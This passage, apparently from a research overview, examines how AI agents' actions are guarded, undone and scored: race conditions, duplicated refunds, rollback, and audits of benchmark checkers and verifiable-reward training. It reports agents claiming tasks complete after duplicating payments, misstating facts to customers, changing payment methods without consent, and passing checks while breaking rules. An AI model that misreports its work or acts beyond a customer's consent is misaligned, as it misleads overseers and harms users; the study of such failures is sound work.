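Even a complete and accurate record can be out of date. Suppose the shop's monitor reads the order at 10:00:00, finds nothing refunded, and approves the agent's refund. A human colleague on the phone with the same customer refunds her at 10:00:01. The agent's refund then runs at 10:00:02. The shop has paid 160 dollars on an 80-dollar order, though both refunds were permissible when someone checked them. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

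Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks by hand and found that 56 left room for such an error, because a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. They then joined pairs of tools so that the second ran straight after the first, without waiting for the model. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. That makes a collision less likely, though a colleague's refund can still arrive within 0.07 seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same race within a single click, where an agent picks a button on a web page and the page changes before the click arrives. The problem has had little attention so far, and a survey of execution security for coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists just two papers on it.

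One remedy is to track versions of the data. LeanGuard attaches a state revision to each database snapshot, a digest that changes whenever the data behind a permission changes. Sankar and colleagues tie each customer confirmation to that revision and to the exact call, and let the agent use each confirmation only once. If the price on the order changes after the customer confirms, the confirmation no longer matches and the agent has to ask again.

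For the colliding refunds, the comparison has to happen when the refund is recorded. The agent's software can send the refund to the database with a condition that the order is still at revision 41. The colleague's refund has moved the order to revision 42, so the database rejects the request and no second payment goes out. This works only if every refund goes through that database, and a colleague's bank transfer may not.

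Locking the order is another option, but it is awkward with agents. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that a lock on a single call ends before the agent has finished planning what to do with the answer, while a lock on the whole job makes unrelated work wait. Atomix groups an agent's reads and writes into a transaction, a set of operations that should take effect together or not at all. It records everything the transaction has read or might change, and lets the transaction finish only when no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. If earlier work has changed something the agent read, Atomix cancels the transaction and the agent can start again from current data.

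### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

The shop can also pay twice when no colleague is involved. Suppose the agent sends the refund call and the connection times out. The payment service may never have received the request, it may have paid but the reply got lost, or it may still be processing the request. The agent receives the same error in all three cases.

LeanGuard's record of the call acts as a reservation, which blocks a retry until the outcome is known. If the shop allows an agent ten refunds a day, a refund with an unknown outcome still counts towards the ten. But if the first request never arrived, the customer gets no refund until somebody investigates.

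The agent could instead read the order record again and resend only if it shows no refund. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this kind of recovery with nine models and simulated services. When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, six frontier models instructed to act exactly once almost always checked first, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still in progress, the same models checked, found nothing, tried again and duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, and no error alerted the agent.

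Li also proves that checking can't solve this by itself. Suppose the refund request is either lost for good or sitting in a queue, where it will run after a delay δ. Every check returns the same result in both cases until the payment appears in the records, which happens after a lag λ. An agent that is certain to complete the refund within some time T when the request is lost must resend it by then. The agent will also resend when the request is queued, because it has seen the same results. If δ is longer than T + λ, the original payment then goes through too, and the refund is paid twice.

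Waiting before checking helps if somebody knows how long a request can take. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

An idempotency key avoids the guesswork. The agent's software attaches this label to one intended operation and repeats it on every retry. The payment service carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result, so resending is harmless whether the first request was lost, finished or still in the queue. In Li's tests, offering keys on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry. Li suggests that the software around the model, rather than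 the model itself, should set one key per operation.

A key prevents duplicates only if the service recognises it, and many services don't. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 business workflows in which the acknowledgement was lost. Plain retries produced a duplicate in 53.33% of trials. Attaching keys to every change reduced that only to 45.42%, because just three of the 12 services used them. In one of those three, which handled subscription renewals, double charges fell from 60% of trials to none.

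Agents usually don't report these errors. Li's agents said the task was complete in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something. But when a service gave them no way to look up past actions, the frontier models asked a human operator for help in 87% of the cases where the service had acted despite an error or delay, and they produced fewer duplicates than with services whose records they could read.

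Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, turn this caution into a rule. Their controller keeps a set B of all the states that fit the evidence so far, and permits an action only if it would add no violation in any of them:

permit(a) ⇔ for every state s in B, a adds no violation in s

After the refund times out, B has three members: not paid, paid, and still in progress. Resending without a key would cause a double payment in the last two, so the controller blocks this, however unlikely they may be. If the order record, which the service updates immediately, then shows no refund, that rules out "paid" but not "in progress". If the service also guarantees that every request finishes within ten minutes, a record that still shows no refund after ten minutes leaves only "not paid", and the agent may resend.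 A key would have made the retry safe from the start unless it had expired, in which case the service may no longer have a record of the first request and would treat the second as new.

In the tests, two models running under this rule reached a certified completion in 30 of 58 cases when a planner recommended the next action, and in 9 of 58 when they received only the evidence. The planner had a list of everything the services might do, including possible delays, but a shop rarely has such a list for its payment provider.

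### What can be undone

Tether can discard a bad change because the files are on a machine it controls. The shop has no disposable copy of its customer's bank account, so it needs another way to undo mistakes that take effect outside its own systems.

Rollback restores stored data to an earlier version. *Cordon* (2026), which describes transactions for agents, reserves it for local changes and requires the system to delay, audit or compensate for anything visible outside. Compensation means taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as cancelling a booking. Database researchers proposed this in 1987 as sagas, which divide a long job into steps and give each step a compensating action. According to *POLAR* (2026), the agent system SagaLLM prepares those actions when it sets up a job and runs them in reverse order if something fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects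 that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating tool and its inputs, and the model may get either wrong.

Atomix avoids some of this by having an engineer classify each tool by its effects in advance. The class determines when the tool may act.

| Kind of effect | Examples | During the job | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database edit, refundable reservation | Atomix lets it happen at once | Atomix runs the compensating action |
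| Bufferable | Write to a local file | Atomix holds it back | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer, physical movement | Atomix holds the call back | The call never goes out |

Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email it was holding. The traveller may still owe the hotel a cancellation fee, and the hotel's staff may have seen the booking before it was cancelled.

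In a recovery test on *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, with faults injected into tool calls at a 30% rate, Atomix finished 57% of the tasks with no duplicates or leftovers, while six alternatives finished between 0% and 7%. A seventh, which restores a saved checkpoint and replays the job from there, did about as well, with 16 successes in 30 to Atomix's 17. But restoring a checkpoint can't recall a sent email, while Atomix, in a separate test, held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. This depends on the engineer having put the email tool in the right class.

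A payment held until the end of the job can still time out when it is sent. If the job ends with both a transfer and an email, the transfer can succeed while the email fails. Software that sits above two independent services can't force them to succeed or fail together, so Atomix reports the half-finished result to an operator.

After that, the shop can only limit the damage. It can send a correction, but as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) observes, it cannot unsend the first email. It can ask the customer to return the second 80 dollars, but she may refuse or have spent it. If a warehouse robot has crushed the parcel, moving the arm back to where it started won't repair it. Li's grading likewise counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

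Few agent systems can undo even their reversible changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Facts that no database holds

The shop counts its 30 days from delivery, and the monitor reads the delivery date from the order record. The date comes from a message that the courier's computer sent to the shop after the courier scanned the label. If the courier scanned the parcel in the van and then left it at the wrong house, the monitor will apply the 30-day rule correctly, but it will count from a delivery that never happened. This doesn't invalidate LeanGuard's proof, which assumes that the monitor's facts match the world.

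For this kind of fact, the shop has to rely on a person's report or an instrument's reading. A parcel locker with a scale can record that something heavy went in, but not whether it was the right parcel. A courier can photograph the doorstep. A digital signature on the courier's record shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. This protects the shop against a forged delivery notice, but not against a courier who signs a delivery record while the parcel is still in the van.

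The same problem arises with physical devices. One of the rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* lets a building's compressor start only if an air damper has opened in the previous three hours. The monitor checks the log for this. If the log entry records only the command to open the damper, the compressor can start even when the damper has jammed. A position sensor would detect the jam if the sensor itself is working.

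Replies from other companies can also be ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a reply that confirms a finished operation from one that only acknowledges a request, and "refund accepted" could be either. If no trustworthy evidence shows which one it is, their controller doesn't mark the task as complete. It can record the outcome as unknown or hand the case to a person, who may have to call the bank.

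## How is the result checked after the agent has finished?

Once a run is over, the shop can compare its records from before and after, instead of having to predict what its agent's calls will do. Most agent benchmarks score runs this way. Many of them publish their tasks and recorded runs, so outside researchers have been able to test the checkers as well as the agents.

### Four ways to check a refund

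*τ-bench* and τ²-bench start every task from a known database and supply a reference solution, the calls that a correct agent would make. Running those calls on a fresh copy of the database produces a reference state s\*, which the checker compares with the state the agent left behind. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, explain that a τ²-bench task can also look for particular calls, or search the agent's messages for required text. For a task that uses the database and the messages, the rule is

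pass ⇔ (s_end = s\*) ∧ (the agent's messages contain all the required text)

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers τ-bench well suited to measuring reliability because this comparison keeps opinion out of the score. Mistakes in the reference solution can still affect the score.

AppWorld simulates a set of everyday apps and runs tests on their data. Some tests check for the change the task required, and others fail the run if the agent changed something it should have left alone.

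OSWorld gives the agent a virtual desktop computer and has a separate checking script for each task. When the agent finishes, the script fetches part of the final state of the machine or its applications and compares it with what the task required (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*).

SWE-bench gives an agent a reported problem to fix in a real software project, then runs the project's tests on the edited code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of tests, which the agent doesn't see, and the edited code must pass both. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

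SWE-bench checks programs, but a shop could apply the same principle to its order records by writing two sets of tests. The table shows what each design would check after the 80-dollar refund if the shop started with a balance of 5,000 dollars.

| Field | Before | After | τ-bench | AppWorld | OSWorld | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount refunded on the order | $0 | $80 | Yes | Yes, as a required change | Yes, if the script reads the order | Yes, in a test that failed before the refund |
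| Shop's balance | $5,000 | $4,920 | Yes | Yes, as a required change | Only if the script reads it | Only if a test reads it |
| Customer's address | 12 Mill Road | 12 Mill Road | Yes | Yes, as something that must not change | Only if the script reads it | Only if a test in the second set reads it |

If the agent pays the refund correctly but overwrites the customer's address, the first two designs would fail the run, while a script that reads only the order would pass it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a state check cover both what the task should affect and what it should not. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist sets requirements for tasks, scoring and reporting. When they applied it to ten benchmarks, they found that seven had flawed methods for deciding whether an agent had succeeded.

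### Why the steps don't count

Two correct agents can issue the same refund through different steps. One may read the order before the customer's profile, and another may read the order twice. Both leave the database in the same state, but a checker that required one exact sequence would wrongly reject at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether τ²-bench tolerates such differences by making harmless changes, such as adding an extra lookup, to the reference solutions for 146 airline and banking tasks. The benchmark accepted every altered solution.

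The same tolerance that lets through a refund paid before the identity check also lets through one made without an eligibility check. If the agent never looks at the delivery date but the parcel happens to have arrived ten days ago, the run passes. Skipping that check costs the shop 80 dollars when the next customer's parcel arrived three months ago.

Cao and colleagues found that 27–78% of successful τ-bench runs failed a further condition, and that excluding these runs could change how models ranked. GPT-5 ranked first of the three models either way, but the other two swapped places on the retail tasks. With the extra conditions, Mistral-Large-3's success rate on those tasks fell from 68% to 16%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%.

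In one of Kimi's full-mark runs, the database ended up correct even though the agent served the customer badly. The customer wanted to move a trip to the next day, and the agent booked the right flights. But it told him that the second flight left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 23:00. When the tool refused the travel certificate he had asked to use, the agent switched to his gift card without asking. The reference solution also used the gift card, so the database matched.

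*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar pattern on τ²-bench. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Newer models also break rules while completing tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients and grades both the outcome and the steps taken to reach it. The agent achieved everything the task required in 921 of 1,974 runs, but it broke a rule in 254 of those. Most often it lacked a necessary permission. Across all runs, the most common type of permission failure was sharing a patient's information without consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases (81.6%) but broke a rule in 36% of those it completed, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

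A benchmark could instead require the agent to take certain steps, as some τ²-bench tasks can. This works when a rule names a specific call, such as looking up the delivery date, but someone has to decide which steps in the reference solution are necessary.

### When a wrong run passes

Some customer requests are against the rules, such as a request to change a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks involved such requests. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. τ-bench also searches the agent's messages for required text, so an agent could have passed a further 2% of airline tasks by pasting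 the whole database into its reply.

The designers of τ²-bench took more care over their tasks. They ran a simulation of each one, reviewed it and refined the instructions (*τ²-Bench* describes the process). The problem remained. In their audit of 146 tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solution, an agent that did nothing, and a set of near-misses, which they made by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one value. They sorted the tasks by what the checker accepted:

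| Tasks | What the checker did |
|---|---|
| 89 | Accepted the correct solutions, rejected the idle agent and rejected every near-miss |
| 33 | Rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near-miss |
| 24 | Could not distinguish the reference solution from doing nothing by comparing databases |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the checker caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. On 23 of the 24 tasks in the last row, the idle agent got full marks, because those tasks didn't require the agent to tell the customer anything either.

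*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a false pass of this kind in a real run. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without using the return tool. The checker passed the run because the database had not changed and nothing in the task's scoring required the return.

A program that checks the wrong thing can also pass bad work. Zhang and colleagues describe an evaluator for a data-processing task that compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

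For code, false passes come mostly from tests that leave some behaviour untested. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers selected after reviewing 1,699. They first added tests for relevant code that the existing tests did not reach. They then generated plausible but wrong patches, which are proposed changes to the code, and wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best submissions. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent that had been first dropped to fifth.

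*SWE-Proof* (2026) overturned an even larger share, 26.8%, by having an auditor look for inputs on which a passing patch and the reference patch behaved differently. This method may count some acceptable patches as wrong. For example, if the problem report doesn't specify a function's error message, a patch can give a different message from the reference and still be a good solution.

### When a right run fails

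The same benchmark can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the company concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task did not specify. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function therefore failed before its code's behavior was tested. In another 18.8%, the tests required work that the task did not describe. The developers of one mathematics library had fixed three problems in a single change. The task described only one of them, but its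 tests covered all three.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every task outside the audit was sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass.

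Other researchers have since repaired the set. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) fixed some tasks and discarded others, leaving 642. A separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, changed 102 tasks, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that 75 of those changes addressed tests that were too narrow.

Fixing tests that accept wrong patches can make them reject valid ones, and vice versa. Before reporting their main results, Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on peculiarities of the reference patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that they revised or removed these tests, which would otherwise have rejected valid alternatives. Another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, has the opposite problem. Its developers wrote checks by hand to accept any implementation that provides the requested function, but on 36 of 106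 tasks, Zhang and colleagues could delete a block of changes from the reference patch and still get full marks.

Agents that operate a screen run into a different set of false alarms. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken. Three of the benchmarks show how much the results varied:

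| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, a revised OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| WorkArena, tasks in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |

One of the broken OSWorld tasks asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In a WebArena case, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker rejected the answer. WorkArena did best in this sample. Its programs check specific fields in business records, which leave less room for valid variation than written answers do. The samples are small, though, and people reviewed only 104 of the 150 runs. The verdicts on the other 46 rely on agreement between two language models.

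OSWorld also went out of date because some of its scripts looked for particular elements on live web pages that were later redesigned. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that 13 of 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked, which lowered one leading open model's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

WebArena's grading could pass wrong answers and fail right ones. Its original checks could accept an answer padded with irrelevant text, and its LLM judge accepted an empty reply on tasks with no valid answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimated that such faults raised scores by 1.4–5.2%. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports correcting 71 tasks with wrong labels, some caused by typing errors and others by mistakes of logic. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a revised release called WebArena-Verified has audited tasks, audited reference answers and deterministic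 evaluators.

People who overrule a checker also need rules. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers could change a failure to a success only with evidence that the agent had met the task's requirements. They gave the most weight to the state of the website, then to screenshots, and the least to the agent's own notes, which could never override what the reviewers observed.

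Vaghasiya and colleagues compared 112 τ²-bench verdicts with those of three experts who had read the full traces. The benchmark was wrong in 11 cases: it failed eight correct runs and passed three incorrect ones. They label this set as retail, although one of their examples concerns flights. In that example, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent answered 708 dollars and made all the correct database changes, but the checker searched its final message for "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

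These error rates do not cancel out, because they were measured on different kinds of samples. Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed, Dong and colleagues examined only runs that had failed, and OpenAI chose tasks that a model found hard. Even if a benchmark had equal numbers of false passes and false alarms, its average score might be about right while its ranking of agents was wrong, because a careless agent would gain from false passes and an inventive one would lose from false alarms. These errors can occur even when the agent isn't trying to exploit the checker.

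### Checking what the agent looked at

The trace can show whether the agent looked up the delivery date, which the shop's database can't. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores traces from agents that answer questions using a company's documents, messages and tickets. For each task, the software uses an observed run to draft a contract, a machine-readable statement of what an agent must check, what it may open and which dates count. A person corrects the draft. A fixed program then scores the agent's answer and trace against the contract, without an LLM judge.

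GroundEval asks three types of question and gives the answer and the evidence different weights for each.

| Type | Example | What the trace should show | Weight of answer | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Did anyone write a report on this incident? | The agent searched the required places before answering no | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Perspective | Could Morgan have known by March 5 that a client might leave? | The agent used only what Morgan's role could open by that date | 0.4 | 0.6 |
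| Counterfactual | Would the report have come sooner if staff had resolved the incident earlier? | The agent retrieved evidence of both the cause and the effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The combined score is

S = (w_a · A + w_e · E) · (1 − v)²

where A is the score for the answer, E is the score for the evidence, w_a and w_e are their weights, and v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke a rule about access or dates. If half of them did, the score falls to a quarter of what it would have been.

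In Flynt's main example, the agent had to say whether, on March 2, 2026, anyone had created a company wiki page involving an employee called Jamie. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that Jamie had created no such page. Flynt showed the question and the reply to two language models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, which scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the evidence 0.273. With evidence weighted at 0.7, the combined score was 0.191.

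The gap is large, but the judges had neither the trace nor the correct answer. A judge able to open the wiki might have found the page. GroundEval scored the answer zero by comparing it with the company's event log, so a plain answer key would have given the same score. The example shows that a fluent reply can mislead a judge that has nothing to check it against, but not that a program does better than a judge with the same evidence.

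Another of Flynt's examples is a better reason to read the trace. The agent had to decide whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. It wrongly said yes, after making seven requests for meeting transcripts that someone in her role could not open. Checking the answer against a key would have revealed the error but not the seven requests.

GroundEval focuses on correct answers that rest on too little evidence or on evidence the agent should not have used. But the agent answered incorrectly in all three of Flynt's detailed cases, so none of them demonstrates that failure. The evidence consists of these case studies and a test of 96 questions, all by one author, with one agent model and a simulated company. Oddly, the model scored higher without access to the company's records than with it on two types of question, with scores of 0.487 versus 0.359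 on Silence questions and 0.220 versus 0.063 on Counterfactual questions. Flynt suggests that the wording of some questions gave away clues, which would explain how the model scored at all without the records but not why it did worse with them.

A trace also contains only what the agent's tools recorded. If the shop's software includes the delivery date in the agent's instructions at the start of a conversation, the agent has no reason to look it up. A contract that requires a lookup would reject a refund even though the agent had checked the date.

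## Which tasks can be scored by a program?

A checker that scores agents on a benchmark can also help train them. If a program can check whether a simulated refund was handled correctly, a developer can have a model attempt thousands of refunds and adjust it towards the attempts that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a verifiable reward is a training score that comes from a program or an exact answer key rather than a person's or model's opinion.

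A typical round of training has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it become less likely.

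In the simplest version, the size of the push for attempt i is its advantage, the difference between its reward r_i and the group's average r̄:

A_i = r_i − r̄

Suppose the model tries a refund eight times and passes twice. The average score is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful for training only while the model passes some attempts and fails others.

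The reward applies to the whole attempt, so if a refund passes even though the agent never looked up the delivery date, training makes that omission more likely too.

The Allen Institute for AI named the method in its Tülu 3 report in November 2024. Two months later, DeepSeek's R1 report showed that training with these rewards could produce long step-by-step reasoning, even in a model that had not first been trained on worked examples.

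### Is checking easier than doing?

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that the success of this training depends on some tasks being much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. From this Wei drew a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

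*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026) summarises Wei's five conditions for an easily checked task. The table applies them to the shop's refund and to a report on whether the shop should open a branch in another city.

| Condition | Refund in a simulated shop | Report on a new branch |
|---|---|---|
| There is an objectively right answer | Yes, the required final state | Only for parts of it, such as rents and population figures |
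| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, an expert needs hours |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes, on copies of the database | Only with many experts |
| The result tracks real quality closely | Mostly, apart from faults in the checker | Experts may disagree |
| The score ranks answers from better to worse | No, unless someone adds partial credit | Yes, but different experts may rank them differently |

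Some tasks take longer to check than to do. NOTA6 cites Wei's observation that checking every fact in an article can take longer than writing it, and that a scientific hypothesis is quick to propose but may take years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. A competition problem becomes easy to mark once somebody has written down the answer, and code becomes easier to check once somebody has written good tests.

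In theory, checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. The intuition that it is comes largely from a class of problems called NP, whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, but NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no program can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

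Anyone with a computer can find two 300-digit prime numbers and multiply them. Someone who receives only the product has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If they also receive the two primes, they can confirm it in a moment.

This suggests that we can meet the objection by requiring evidence along with the answer. For example, a buyer could refuse any program that comes without a proof that it stops. This works only if the evidence exists in a form that a checker can follow. In software security, a working attack proves that a program has a hole, but no number of failed attacks proves that it has none, because that is a claim about every possible input. A formal proof could establish it, but only for the attacks that its specification covers. Similarly, a program can confirm one of the shop's refunds by reading one record, but confirming that the agent told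 the customer nothing false means checking every statement it made.

Wei's law therefore works better as a prediction about training than as a claim about work in general. It can be used to predict which tasks models should improve on fastest, but not how much useful work consists of such tasks. The objection also becomes more serious during training, because training keeps the attempts that pass the checker, whatever the reason they pass.

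### From proofs to advice

Passing an automatic check can establish very different things depending on the task. The table lists the checks roughly from strongest to weakest, and the times are approximate.

| Task | What a program can check | What the check leaves out | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows from the axioms | Why the theorem is true and whether it matters | Seconds to hours |
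| Exact answer | The answer matches a key | The reasoning, and mistakes in the key | Almost at once |
| Program with tests | The code gives the right results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and how easy the code is to maintain | Seconds to hours |
| Database or business task | The final records match the required ones | Most of the steps, and anything outside the database | At the end of the run |
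| Computer use | Chosen files, settings or page contents are right | Side effects that the script does not inspect | At the end of the run |
| Scientific prediction | A measurement agrees with the prediction | Whether the explanation behind it is right | Hours to years |
| Research report | The cited pages exist and contain the quoted figures | Omissions, and the quality of the argument | Minutes for citations, years for some conclusions |
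| Advice or negotiation | The parties agreed on certain terms | What would have happened otherwise | Weeks to years, or never |

The order is debatable. A confirmed prediction may provide more information about the world than a matching database does, but it takes much longer to get and gives less evidence about whether the method was sound.

#### Proofs

In Lean, the proof language used for LeanGuard and Tether, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. This is very convenient for training because every valid proof earns the same reward, however inelegant, while a persuasive argument with a hole in it earns nothing.

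The obstacle used to be the effort needed to write such proofs. Langley recalls that the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and building the software. Models now do much of this writing.

The largest example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and published it on November 20, 2026. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, confirmed that both the statement and the proof were correct. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) reports that two independent kernels accepted the whole proof, one in 27 minutes and 42 seconds and the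 other in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years, so this is a very clear case of Wei's asymmetry.

People still had to establish that the formal statement matched what Riemann meant, which was easier than usual because Alpöge had used an expert-reviewed definition already in Mathlib. A kernel also doesn't explain a proof. The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *黎曼猜想证明获认证* that Alpöge's notes on the argument run to a few pages, while a conventional write-up of the full proof might exceed 250,000. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they have yet to do most of the work of understanding why.

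The kernel is also part of the trusted base, and it can have soundness bugs, which could let it accept a false proof. After two rounds of work on such bugs in August 2026, Lean's developers added four more kernels to the standard release, so a false proof would have to get past all the kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that one of them, con-leche, has its own proof of consistency, and that a second version of it in another programming language guards against compiler faults.

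OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on October 6 and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). If someone had tried to formalise the faulty argument, Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

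About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 that people or models have to check by reading. We can't infer from three withdrawals in a day how many of those contain errors. Even when a manuscript includes code, its main result may not have been checked. Xena counts around 38 cases out of 290 in which the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

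#### Answer keys

An answer key can show only that the model and the person who wrote the key reached the same answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. Physicists often state such results as formulas, and one formula can be written in many equivalent ways. A language model could judge whether two formulas match, but the researchers wanted to avoid its errors, so they rewrote the problems to have numerical answers. One contributor, for example, had asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The researchers added values for the axion's speed, the material's refractive index and so on, and asked for the rate at two masses.

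OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than three dollars. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that it scored nearly 90% when the full set was first ready. The researchers then asked the contributors about the apparent mistakes and found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions. After the contributors corrected these errors, Astra's answers were right in every such case.

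A wrong key rejects right answers, but it passes a wrong answer only if the model makes the same mistake as the key's author. That is unlikely to happen by chance when the answer is a long decimal number. It is more likely if both relied on the same help, and Chandra and colleagues say that some contributors had used AI tools on their problems.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit by physicists at Yale and elsewhere, found that such faults are common. Experts examined apparent errors on six physics benchmarks and attributed each to the model, the grading program or the benchmark's creators. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the model was at fault in only four of 152 cases. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model was at fault in 12 of 250 cases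 across all six.

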